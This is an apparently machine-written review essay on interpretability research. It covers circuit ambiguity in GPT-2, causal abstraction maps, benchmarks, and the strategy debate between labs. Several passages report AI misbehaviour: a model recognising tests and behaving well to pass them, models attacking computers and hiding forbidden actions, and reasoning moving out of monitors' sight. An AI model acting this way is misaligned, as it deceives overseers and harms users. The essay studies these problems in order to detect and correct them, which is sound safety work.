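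A blog series on similar small networks had a more hopeful result. The post *poking and editing the circuits* reports that the researchers couldn't choose between their two best circuits by comparing outputs. The next post, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, reports that interventions helped them decide.

### Different circuits in GPT-2

A real language model might be less ambiguous than a toy network, since its tasks are harder. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, tested this on GPT-2, using the task of choosing between two names and eight other benchmark tasks. Their method learns which of the model's edges to keep while setting all the others to zero. It then searches again, with a penalty for reusing the same edges:

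loss = task error + penalty for edges kept + penalty if the edges left out can do the task + penalty for edges reused

Two circuits for the name task had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, each about 4% of the total. Both gave the right name every time. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of all the edges in either circuit. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. On the other eight tasks, the overlap was between 5.1% and 11%, and every circuit was right at least 91% of the time.

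Other circuit-finding methods were also inconsistent. One gave different circuits depending on the order in which it checked the attention heads in a layer. Another gave different circuits when the researchers replaced the names in the prompts, which shouldn't matter for the task. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that changing several search settings produced many different circuits in GPT-2 small.

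Chen and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop describing a circuit as *the* mechanism for a task. They still consider such a circuit meaningful, but as one of many that can do the same job. They distinguish this redundancy from self-repair, in which backup heads take over after damage, because they believe the alternative circuits are already active when the model runs normally.

The evidence for that last claim is weaker. A circuit that works when 96% of the edges are set to zero may not be what the model relies on, because the model is never normally in that state. Removing the first circuit and keeping everything else lowered accuracy to 46%, slightly below guessing, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges remained. Either the 96 edges that the circuits share are disproportionately important, or the second circuit works only when most of the model is switched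 off. In both cases, the second circuit does not work as an independent alternative inside the full model.

The circuits may also share more of a common core than their low overlap suggests. Across 20 searches for name circuits, 7,382 different edges appeared at least once, and 11 appeared every time. Twenty random circuits of this size would almost never share even one edge. Using the 11 shared edges alone gave the right answer more than 90% of the time, and using just three of them gave it 86.7% of the time. Removing those three from the full model reduced its accuracy from 100% to 31.2%.

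Chen and colleagues reply that none of the three is essential on its own, since removing any one left accuracy at 99.8% or higher. When they split the task in two by the order of the names, they also found good circuits without any of the three. The dispute therefore depends partly on what counts as one task.

One of their comparisons suggests how to reduce the ambiguity. As in the XOR example, fewer explanations fit when they have to account for more of what the model does. When the search only required circuits to favour the right name, the two least similar circuits overlapped by 6%. When it required them to reproduce the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, the lowest overlap rose to 34%.

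### Matching an algorithm to a network

Researchers can start with an algorithm and test whether the network follows it, instead of finding a circuit and then working out what it does. In this approach, called causal abstraction, the network counts as implementing the algorithm if changing a step in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network.

Take the text "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". A simple algorithm for this has two steps:

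1. Check whether the giver is the first or the second person named.
2. Output the other person.

In a second text, the first person named is the giver. If we copy the result of step 1 from the second text into the first, the algorithm treats Juana as the giver and outputs "Kristi". If the network follows the algorithm, some part of its activations should hold the result of step 1, and copying that part from the second text into the first should make the network output "Kristi" too. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

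The result of step 1 may be spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore use a reversible function φ, called an alignment map, to rearrange the activations before they make the swap:

h_new = φ⁻¹( φ(h₁), with some entries replaced by those of φ(h₂) )

Here h₁ and h₂ are the network's activations on the two texts. Training adjusts φ to maximize the agreement. Usually φ is a rotation, which amounts to assuming that the model stores the result along certain directions.

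Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires a rotation, though. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if φ can be any reversible function, almost any algorithm that solves a task fits any network that solves it. Their theorem assumes that:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can;
- no layer loses information about the input;
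- every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output;
- the network has enough room for the algorithm's steps, in the right order;
- the network solves the task.

The map φ can act roughly as a giant lookup table. Since the activations at any layer still identify the input, φ can compute the result of step 1 and put it in the chosen entries. After the swap, φ⁻¹ can return activations that happen to produce the answer the algorithm requires. The agreement is then perfect, but it comes from the map's computation rather than the model's.

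Sutter and colleagues also showed that such maps can be learned in practice, by training reversible neural networks as maps for Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the models with 160 million or more had learned the name task. With the most flexible maps, agreement reached 100% even for models with random weights, at every size. This goes beyond the theorem, because a model with random weights doesn't solve the task. Those models contained no algorithm to find, so it must have come from the map.

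A flexible map can also hide real differences between layers. In a small network trained to compare pairs of inputs, maps limited to rotations matched the algorithm well in the first two layers and much worse in the third. This difference seemed to show where the network kept the intermediate results. With flexible maps, agreement was nearly perfect in all three layers, and it exceeded 80% even when the network was random.

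### Ways to narrow the choice

The simplest response is to allow only rotations. In the largest Pythia model, the ability to do the task appeared around training step 3,000, and agreement under a rotation rose with it, whereas agreement under the most flexible map was close to 100% from the start. Agreement under a rotation therefore seems to measure something about the model.

Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but can't justify it formally. Agreement under a rotation was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a rotation may learn part of the task. Restricting the map also assumes that the model stores information along directions, which Hewitt and others dispute. If the model stores a result in some other way, a rotation will miss it, but a more complicated map may find a result that isn't there. When there is no good reason to assume that information is stored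 along directions, Sutter and colleagues recommend examining how agreement changes as the map becomes more complex.

Testing on new inputs is a more direct check. Agreement was low when the map was tested on texts with different names from those in its training texts. A lookup table would fail in the same way, since a table built for Juana and Kristi has no entries for Anna and Tom. This test doesn't depend on how the model stores information, so researchers could apply it to any kind of map.

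#### A shared benchmark

Researchers often test their methods on tasks of their own choosing, which makes the results hard to compare. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025, provides shared tasks, models and altered prompts, and keeps some test data private. It has one track for methods that find circuits and another for methods that find where a model represents a particular variable, such as the country a city is in.

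For circuits, the benchmark computes

faithfulness = (m circuit − m empty) / (m model − m empty)

where m measures how strongly the network prefers the right answer to the answer for the altered prompt. It does this for nine circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model, and measures how far faithfulness is from 1 across them. A score of 0 means that the circuits behave exactly like the model.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a competition on MIB. For the name task in GPT-2, where lower scores are better, random circuits scored 0.75 and the best methods scored 0.02. One successful team recalculated each edge's importance on different data samples and dropped edges that helped in some samples and hurt in others. Combining several methods also worked well.

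Such a comparison can show that a method works well on one model but poorly on another. One method, which rates whole paths through the network, was among the best on GPT-2, at 0.02, but scored 0.57 on the same task with Qwen-2.5, where random circuits scored 0.72.

In the other track, non-linear methods brought large improvements. This could be because models store some variables in complicated ways, or because the methods have become better at supplying the answer themselves, as the flexible maps did. MIB's private test data for the name task includes new names, which should help detect a map that has only memorised the old ones. Running the same methods on untrained models would show how much of the improvement comes from the methods.

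MIB scores each circuit separately, so it can't show which of several circuits is right. Two circuits with few edges in common could both score close to 0. Chen and colleagues criticise MIB for rewarding the smallest circuit that works, as if every task had a single essential core.

### What each kind of evidence supports

Many disputes about internal explanations arise because a claim is stronger than the experiment behind it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort evidence with a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who distinguishes associations, interventions and counterfactuals. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests:

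| Evidence | Question | What a positive result supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do some activations predict refusal? | A probe can detect refusal at this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing them change how often the model refuses? | The change works on the tested prompts | This is the mechanism for refusal, or the change works on new jailbreaks |
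| Counterfactual | Would a change have made the model refuse this particular request? | It would have done so in this run | The same change works on other requests |

By this standard, the label on a sparse autoencoder feature usually describes an association. It may predict when the feature is active on new text without showing what the feature does. A circuit has usually passed an intervention test. This shows that removing the circuit affects the output, but it doesn't rule out that another circuit could produce the same output. The swap that made Claude 3.5 Haiku answer "Sacramento" was also an intervention, so it supports a claim about what certain features do on that prompt.

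Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without carefully controlled data. A researcher can rerun the same prompt with different activations as often as they like, but interpreting the change is difficult. To find out what the model would have done if it had recognised a request as harmful, for example, the researcher has to know which change to the activations represents exactly that recognition and nothing else.

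The data can also make some questions impossible to answer. If every negative text in a dataset is about politics and every positive one is about sport, no method can determine from that dataset whether a direction represents sentiment or topic. Researchers would need to collect texts in which sentiment and topic vary separately. Joshi and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state which quantity they are measuring, which interventions they used, and which explanations they can't distinguish using the results.

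### When more than one explanation will do

Some researchers do expect a single right answer. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* distinguishes explanations that produce the same outputs as a model from those that also match its internal steps, layer by layer, and argues that only one ideal explanation matches both. In the XOR network, circuits A and B both produce the right outputs, but only the explanation with all four neurons also matches the internal steps. Even if the ideal explanation is unique, researchers still need evidence to identify it, and the usual tests of faithfulness often don't provide that evidence.

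*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as a simplified model of the network that should answer a chosen set of questions, so different questions may call for different explanations. If several explanations answer the chosen questions equally well, researchers should report all of them, or at least say that the evidence doesn't favor one over the others.

For many purposes, an explanation that predicts the model's behavior is enough, even if other explanations predict it equally well. Someone who wants to predict the XOR network's output can use either circuit, because both give the same output on every ordinary input. The circuit for choosing between two names led to the correct prediction that an extra "Mary" would cause errors, which was useful whether or not other circuits exist.

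Repairing a model requires a more complete explanation. Suppose a developer wants to stop the XOR network from computing XOR, knows only about circuit A, and removes its two neurons. The network will still compute XOR, because circuit B is intact. A developer trying to remove a dangerous ability from a language model could make the same mistake, and so must either know every route that can produce the behaviour or test the repaired model directly.

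Success on the tested prompts also doesn't show that a repair will keep working under other conditions. For example, steering the web agent worked much less well after the format of its action list changed. To find out whether a repair will keep working, the developer needs to test it under conditions in which the remaining explanations make different predictions, but doesn't need to narrow them down to one.

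## Which targets should interpretability research put first?

Explaining a model completely takes far more work than explaining it well enough to predict its next mistake, and few people do either. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that 30 to 60 full-time researchers were applying simple tools that work on a model's internals to particular safety problems. The review's page *Reverse engineering* estimates that 100 to 200 people were trying to reverse-engineer networks. Two of the best-known teams have announced a move towards applying simple tools to particular problems, Google DeepMind's in December 2025 and Anthropic's in December 2026.

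### The case for complete mechanisms

The main argument for reverse engineering is that it can predict how a model will behave in situations nobody has tested. Gao and colleagues knew that their model closed the brackets of a list by averaging a signal over the whole list, so they predicted that it would make errors on long lists, and it did. A developer who had only watched the model handle short lists correctly, even a thousand of them, would have had no reason to expect those errors.

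*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) distinguishes explanations for non-specialists from explanations for theorists. Theorists have to combine several experimental methods, test hypotheses and refine their theories, as biologists do when they work out how the parts of an organism fit together. On this view, a system's safety depends on how it works as a whole, which separate explanations of individual outputs don't show.

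The argument assumes what *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* calls the "Explanatory View Hypothesis", that networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand. If the hypothesis is false, a complete account of a network might be as hard to understand as its weights.

Cammarata is the most prominent optimist. Because he finds most neurons readable, he wants researchers to study the network itself, watch data flow through it and have AI agents run large-scale experiments. He calls his retrained image classifier the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands. The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* that OpenAI had discussed an acquisition or partnership with Goodfire, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's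 work.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind once shared this ambition. According to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, he now considers its strongest form "probably dead" and sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking. Leo Gao, who led the work on weight-sparse transformers, still defends it as a long-term bet. He argues that a deep understanding should hold up better as models change than tools fitted to one model.

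The labour required is the part of the objection most likely to weaken. A trained researcher needed an hour or two to read a single attribution graph, but AI agents have already described the neurons of a 35-billion-parameter model. People would still have to check whether the agents' explanations were true, which is hard even for explanations people write themselves.

### Starting from a problem

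In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain the change of direction by Google DeepMind's team. They propose to work directly on problems that matter for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence, and to measure progress by results.

Their leading example comes from Anthropic. When the company ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from the activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. They didn't need to know how the model recognised a test to do this. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says this work influenced his thinking.

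The team calls its real goal a North Star and looks for a proxy task, an objective test that tracks progress towards it. A researcher should ask in advance whether success on the task would change their mind about how close the goal is, and choose a different task if it wouldn't.

The team arrived at this rule after spending much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. The researchers had compared designs by how accurately they reconstructed the activations with a given number of active features. A perfect reconstruction would have been a clear success, but nobody could say what a slightly smaller error meant. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* acknowledges that the team learned little in the first six months about whether the method could make activations interpretable. The team learned more from predicting that a classifier built on a few readable features would handle unfamiliar inputs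 better than an ordinary probe, which turned out to be wrong.

Some readers objected that important science doesn't start this way. One commenter asked how Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be good for, and worried that researchers were giving up on understanding intelligence. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements, which could greatly reduce the risks from AI. The DeepMind team leaves room for curiosity and doesn't ask others to stop reverse engineering, so the disagreement is partly about where talented people should spend the next few years.

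A more practical objection is that a proxy can stop tracking the goal without anyone noticing. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* supports the change of direction but finds no account of how a researcher would detect this. The 8% figure, for example, is more believable than 0%, but it could be too low or too high as an estimate of the rate without any awareness. It could be too low because the steering only partly removed the model's awareness, and too high because steering can alter behaviour in other ways.

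In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, the blogger yogesh thinks researchers have to choose between understanding a model and improving a metric. Shone and Dunlap's findings support this worry. They examined models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A team that measured only accuracy on hazardous questions would have counted these methods as successes. But the team could catch the problem with a harder task, such as recovering the knowledge after the model has supposedly forgotten it, and wouldn't need a full account of how the model hides it.

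### Investigating what models have done

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim to break a network into interpretable components and describe how they interact. Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. The team now favours research that is likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

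A model's output may reveal less of its reasoning than it used to. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their reasoning internally, monitors will have to inspect activations directly.

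The other reason is that Claude and other models have caused real incidents, including attacking people's computers and trying to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted and which part of its context led to the decision, and they have to explain the answer to the public. Lindsey considers these natural questions for interpretability. The team also wants to anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment.

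Anthropic's team still does basic science on model cognition and how training generalises, but it works at several levels of abstraction instead of only studying the smallest components. For instance, a description of a model's unspoken suspicion can be useful before anyone has traced the neurons that produce it.

This agenda resembles DeepMind's, but an incident makes a poor proxy task. Unlike a benchmark, which has a score and many examples, an incident often leaves investigators with one transcript and no known answer to check against, so they can easily accept a convincing explanation of the cause that is hard to test. In the inquiry into the attacks by Claude Mythos 5, for example, the readings of the model's activations were inconclusive, and Anthropic couldn't identify a single root cause in training.

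Monitoring has a different weakness, because serious misbehaviour is rare. A monitor with a 0.1% false alarm rate would wrongly flag about 1,000 of every million harmless sessions. Even a good monitor would therefore leave many alarms to investigate, and investigators will need a way to tell a real intention from a description that a verbalizer has made up.

### Finding a fault, fixing it and proving the fix

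Software engineers rarely understand all of a large program. To debug it, they find the part responsible for a fault, change that part, and check that they haven't broken anything else. A proposal called debuggability sets the same goal for language models, but with a stricter final check.

To find the mechanism responsible for the fault, researchers need more evidence than activations that accompany it. They have to search a stated range of inputs for counterexamples, where the fault occurs without the mechanism or the mechanism is active without the fault. In the XOR network described earlier, this search would show that circuit A isn't the whole explanation, since the network still works without it. The researchers then change the mechanism in a way that affects the fault but not other behaviour. Finally, they certify the result by proving that it holds for every input in the range.

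The bracket-counting circuit shows what a certificate could look like. Suppose again that it closes two brackets when opening brackets make up more than 15% of the tokens, and one bracket otherwise. In a list of n tokens, two opening brackets are a share of 2/n, which is above 0.15 for up to 13 tokens. One opening bracket is a share of 1/n, which is below 0.15 for 7 tokens or more. The rule is therefore correct for every list of 7 to 13 tokens with one or two opening brackets. It fails on a list of 6 tokens with one opening bracket, where it closes two, and on a list of 14 tokens with two opening brackets, where it closes only one.

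A certificate of this kind is much stronger than a good test result, but it covers only the rule. Researchers would also have to prove that no other part of the network can override it. They couldn't test every text, because a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁰⁶ texts of 20 tokens. The proof would have to cover large groups of inputs at once, which is easier for sums and thresholds than for much of a transformer. Many dangerous behaviours also can't be defined as precisely as "all lists of 7 to 13 tokens". It is unclear, for example, exactly which inputs count as "requests for help with a cyberattack". For now, the proposal suits small and well-defined parts of a model.

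### Are mechanisms the wrong level?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has doubted for years that reverse engineering would work. He and Laura Hiscott explain why in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They regard a language model as a complex system, in which many weak connections produce patterns that no single component explains. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking every molecule, and psychologists don't explain a decision by adding up what each neuron contributes.

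Their argument about compression is more specific. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might fill a paragraph, which is less than a kilobyte and over a billion times smaller. If a description that short captured what the model does, the model presumably wouldn't need to be so large. A shorter explanation has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

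Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite past findings that did not generalize well. In 2021, researchers found a neuron in BERT that seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but the pattern vanished when they used a different set of texts. In 2023, DeepMind spent months studying how its 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla did one task. It found components that seemed responsible, but they did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the field's returns "roughly nonexistent" and recommend giving it fewer resources.

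Hendrycks and Hiscott favour representation engineering, which works with patterns of activity across many neurons. Researchers find a direction in this activity that corresponds to a property such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken it. Hendrycks and Hiscott note that a model often keeps its general behaviour even when researchers remove entire layers. They think this suggests that the model's organisation matters more than its individual parts.

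The compression argument is much stronger against a complete explanation than against a partial one. The account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from Dallas to Austin fits in a paragraph because it leaves out nearly everything else the model can do, but it still let researchers predict how swapping the state would change the answer. However, the scrambled request for malware, where error nodes hid the reason for the refusal, suggests that partial accounts often can't yet cover the unusual cases that matter for safety.

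The record is also less one-sided than the essay implies. The essay's list of failures includes saliency maps, which explain the input and not the mechanism, and some of those maps passed the randomisation tests. Working at a higher level, the proposed alternative, doesn't by itself make an explanation more general, and it has failed in a similar way to the work on Chinchilla. For instance, the steering that corrected a web agent's invented actions lost much of its effect when the list of actions was reformatted.

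Still, later work has partly supported Hendrycks and Hiscott. Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5, which DeepMind's team chose as its leading example, used a steering direction, the kind of tool the two recommend. Anthropic also used a tool that describes whole activations to help trace Claude's unexpected replies in Russian to faulty training data. These results contradict the claim that looking inside models achieves nothing, but they don't show that researchers need to describe a mechanism neuron by neuron.

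### Building explanations into the model

All of these positions take the trained model as given. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) instead change how the model is trained. They work at the company Guide Labs with Julius Adebayo, who led the randomisation tests of heatmaps. They argue that explanations of ordinary models are unreliable because training does nothing to make the explanation part of the computation.

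They first needed labels. Their system, Atlas, extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents, reduced them to more than 33,000 concepts, and annotated over a trillion tokens of text. The researchers then placed a concept module between the main transformer and its output. In simplified form, the logit of a token y becomes

logit of y = Σₖ cₖ (eₖ · w) + r · w

where cₖ is the strength of concept k, eₖ is its direction, w contains the output weights for y, and r is everything the named concepts don't cover. Suppose that "medicine" has a strength of 2 and contributes 1.5 per unit, "dosage" contributes 0.8 in all, and the remainder contributes 0.4. The logit is 3 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 4.2. If a user sets "medicine" to zero and leaves the other parts alone, the logit falls to exactly 1.2. No second network has to approximate the model, so the problem of error nodes doesn't arise at this step.

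Their main model, Steerling-8B, also avoids a problem with baselines. It is a diffusion language model, which is trained to fill in hidden tokens in a text instead of only predicting the next one. This teaches it to represent a missing token, so an attribution method can remove a word without giving the model an input unlike those it was trained on.

Madsen and colleagues tested the usual objection to such constraints, that they make a model worse, by training families of models with and without the concept module across a thousandfold range of compute. The module reduced performance by a small amount that didn't grow with scale, while their measures of interpretability improved. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained on 2 to 16 times as much compute. The module holds 4% of the model's parameters, and Madsen and colleagues estimate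 that it would hold less than 1% at the size of the leading models. Weight-sparse transformers are far less efficient, needing at least 100 times the compute of ordinary models.

But the module sits at the end of the network. It shows which concepts contributed to a token, but the transformer that calculates their strengths is as hard to interpret as any other. For the Dallas question, it might show that "Texas" contributed to "Austin", but not how the model got from Dallas to Texas. Steerling-8B is also small by current standards. A model could carry a dangerous plan outside the 33,000 named concepts. Madsen and colleagues report that larger models route more of their predictions through concepts, which helps, but an auditor would care most about the part that bypasses them.

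### Deciding what an explanation is for

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* that researchers invent methods before defining what an explanation should achieve. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answer questions about 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, 11% formally defined their goal, and 11% included a study with users. The researchers checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them.

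They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, of whom 24 used input attribution, applying 16 techniques between them. Fifteen said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, and eight either hadn't tested whether their explanations matched the model or had assumed that they did. Yet about three quarters found the methods at least moderately helpful. Imperfect explanations may still be useful, or people may like explanations they have misunderstood, as earlier research has found.

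Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that interpretability cannot count on succeeding before it has a theory, as deep learning did, because it lacks a clear signal of which methods are better. In deep learning, better methods made better predictions. Without such a signal, new interpretability methods can accumulate without anyone knowing which are improvements. DeepMind made a similar complaint about its own work on sparse autoencoders, and a proxy task is one way to supply the signal. Moshkovitz and colleagues direct their criticism at methods meant to help particular people, and exempt research on model internals aimed mainly at scientific understanding.

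### Who needs which explanation?

Suppose a bank uses a model to assess loan applications. An applicant, a developer and an auditor may all ask why the model behaved as it did, but they need different answers:

| | Question | Useful explanation | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | Why did the bank refuse this loan, and would a change help? | Main factors in this decision, and results for altered applications | A plausible reason that played no part |
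| Developer | What causes this error, and how can I stop it? | A pathway through the model or its training, tested by intervention | A repair that works only on tested cases |
| Auditor | Does the model have aims that its developers don't know about? | Unwritten content in the activations, checked against behaviour | An invented aim, or a missed one |

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act begins to address the applicant's question. It gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in a decision, and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, the person believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, and the decision-maker relied on a system from the Act's list of high-risk uses. That list includes assessing a person's creditworthiness. The bank that uses the system,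 rather than its developer, must give the explanation.

Under the Act, Article 86 was set to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the main requirements for these high-risk systems until as late as December 2027. The proposal would also delay the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, which Article 86 depends on, but not Article 86 itself. This leaves room for dispute about when an applicant can rely on the right.

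A circuit diagram wouldn't help this applicant much. A list of the most influential entries in the application comes closer to what Article 86 describes, and input attribution can produce one. But Bilodeau and colleagues showed that attribution scores may not reveal whether a higher income would have helped. The bank can find out by rerunning the model with a higher income. Article 86 doesn't explicitly require this, although many applicants would find the answer more useful than a ranking.

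If the bank uses a language model, the reasons the model writes could be good reasons for refusing a loan and still not be the reasons for this refusal, as the experiments with unmentioned hints showed. Before passing them on, the bank would have to test them, for instance by changing the applicant's stated debts and seeing whether the decision changes. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, only 3 of the 34 respondents gave compliance with regulations as a goal, so researchers have had little reason to develop explanations for this purpose.

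The developer can accept an explanation that no applicant would understand if it leads to a lasting fix. If the developer can change only the prompt, attribution may be enough, as Molnar argues. The auditor has the hardest task because they don't know what to look for. A high-quality answer to the wrong question doesn't help them, so tools that describe content without a preset list of concepts are valuable even when they are often wrong. The auditor also needs access to the weights, which a bank or an applicant may never have.

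### What would change people's minds?

Much of the dispute is about how to allocate researchers and time. DeepMind's researchers don't want others to stop reverse engineering, Anthropic's researchers continue with basic science, and Hendrycks and Hiscott accept some research on mechanisms. They disagree more seriously about whether partial understanding lasts, whether networks are simple enough to explain fully, and how soon anyone will need the results.

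The first of these can be tested experimentally. Two teams could repair the same fault, one by tracing its mechanism and the other with the simplest method that improves the score. An independent group would then test both repairs on new prompt formats, deliberate attacks and the next version of the model. If the repairs based on mechanisms regularly lasted longer, the case for DeepMind's approach would weaken. If both failed equally often, the extra months spent tracing mechanisms would be hard to justify.

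If every neuron in a network had a label, Cammarata would expect researchers to be able to combine the labels into accounts that predict what the model does with strange inputs. Hendrycks would expect the accounts to fail on those inputs. Testing this requires texts that the people writing the labels haven't seen. It also requires comparing the accounts' predictions with those made by just reading the prompt, as testingthewaters proposed.

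The most persuasive result for Anthropic's agenda would be a monitor that raises an alarm about a serious action before the model's text gives any sign of it, with few enough false alarms for people to investigate them all. Models with deliberately planted motives are safer to practice on, but auditors who succeed with them may not succeed with motives that nobody planted. Madsen and colleagues' proposal is simpler to test. Another developer could train a much larger model with their concept module and check whether the module's overhead stays fixed, and whether auditors find a planted aim in that model more often than in an ordinary model of the same ability.

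Experiments can't as easily settle how soon the results are needed. A researcher who expects very powerful systems within two or three years has good reason to prefer a monitor that works now, even if they agree with Gao that a deeper understanding would eventually be worth more. Faster AI agents could bring that understanding sooner but also leave less time to use it.
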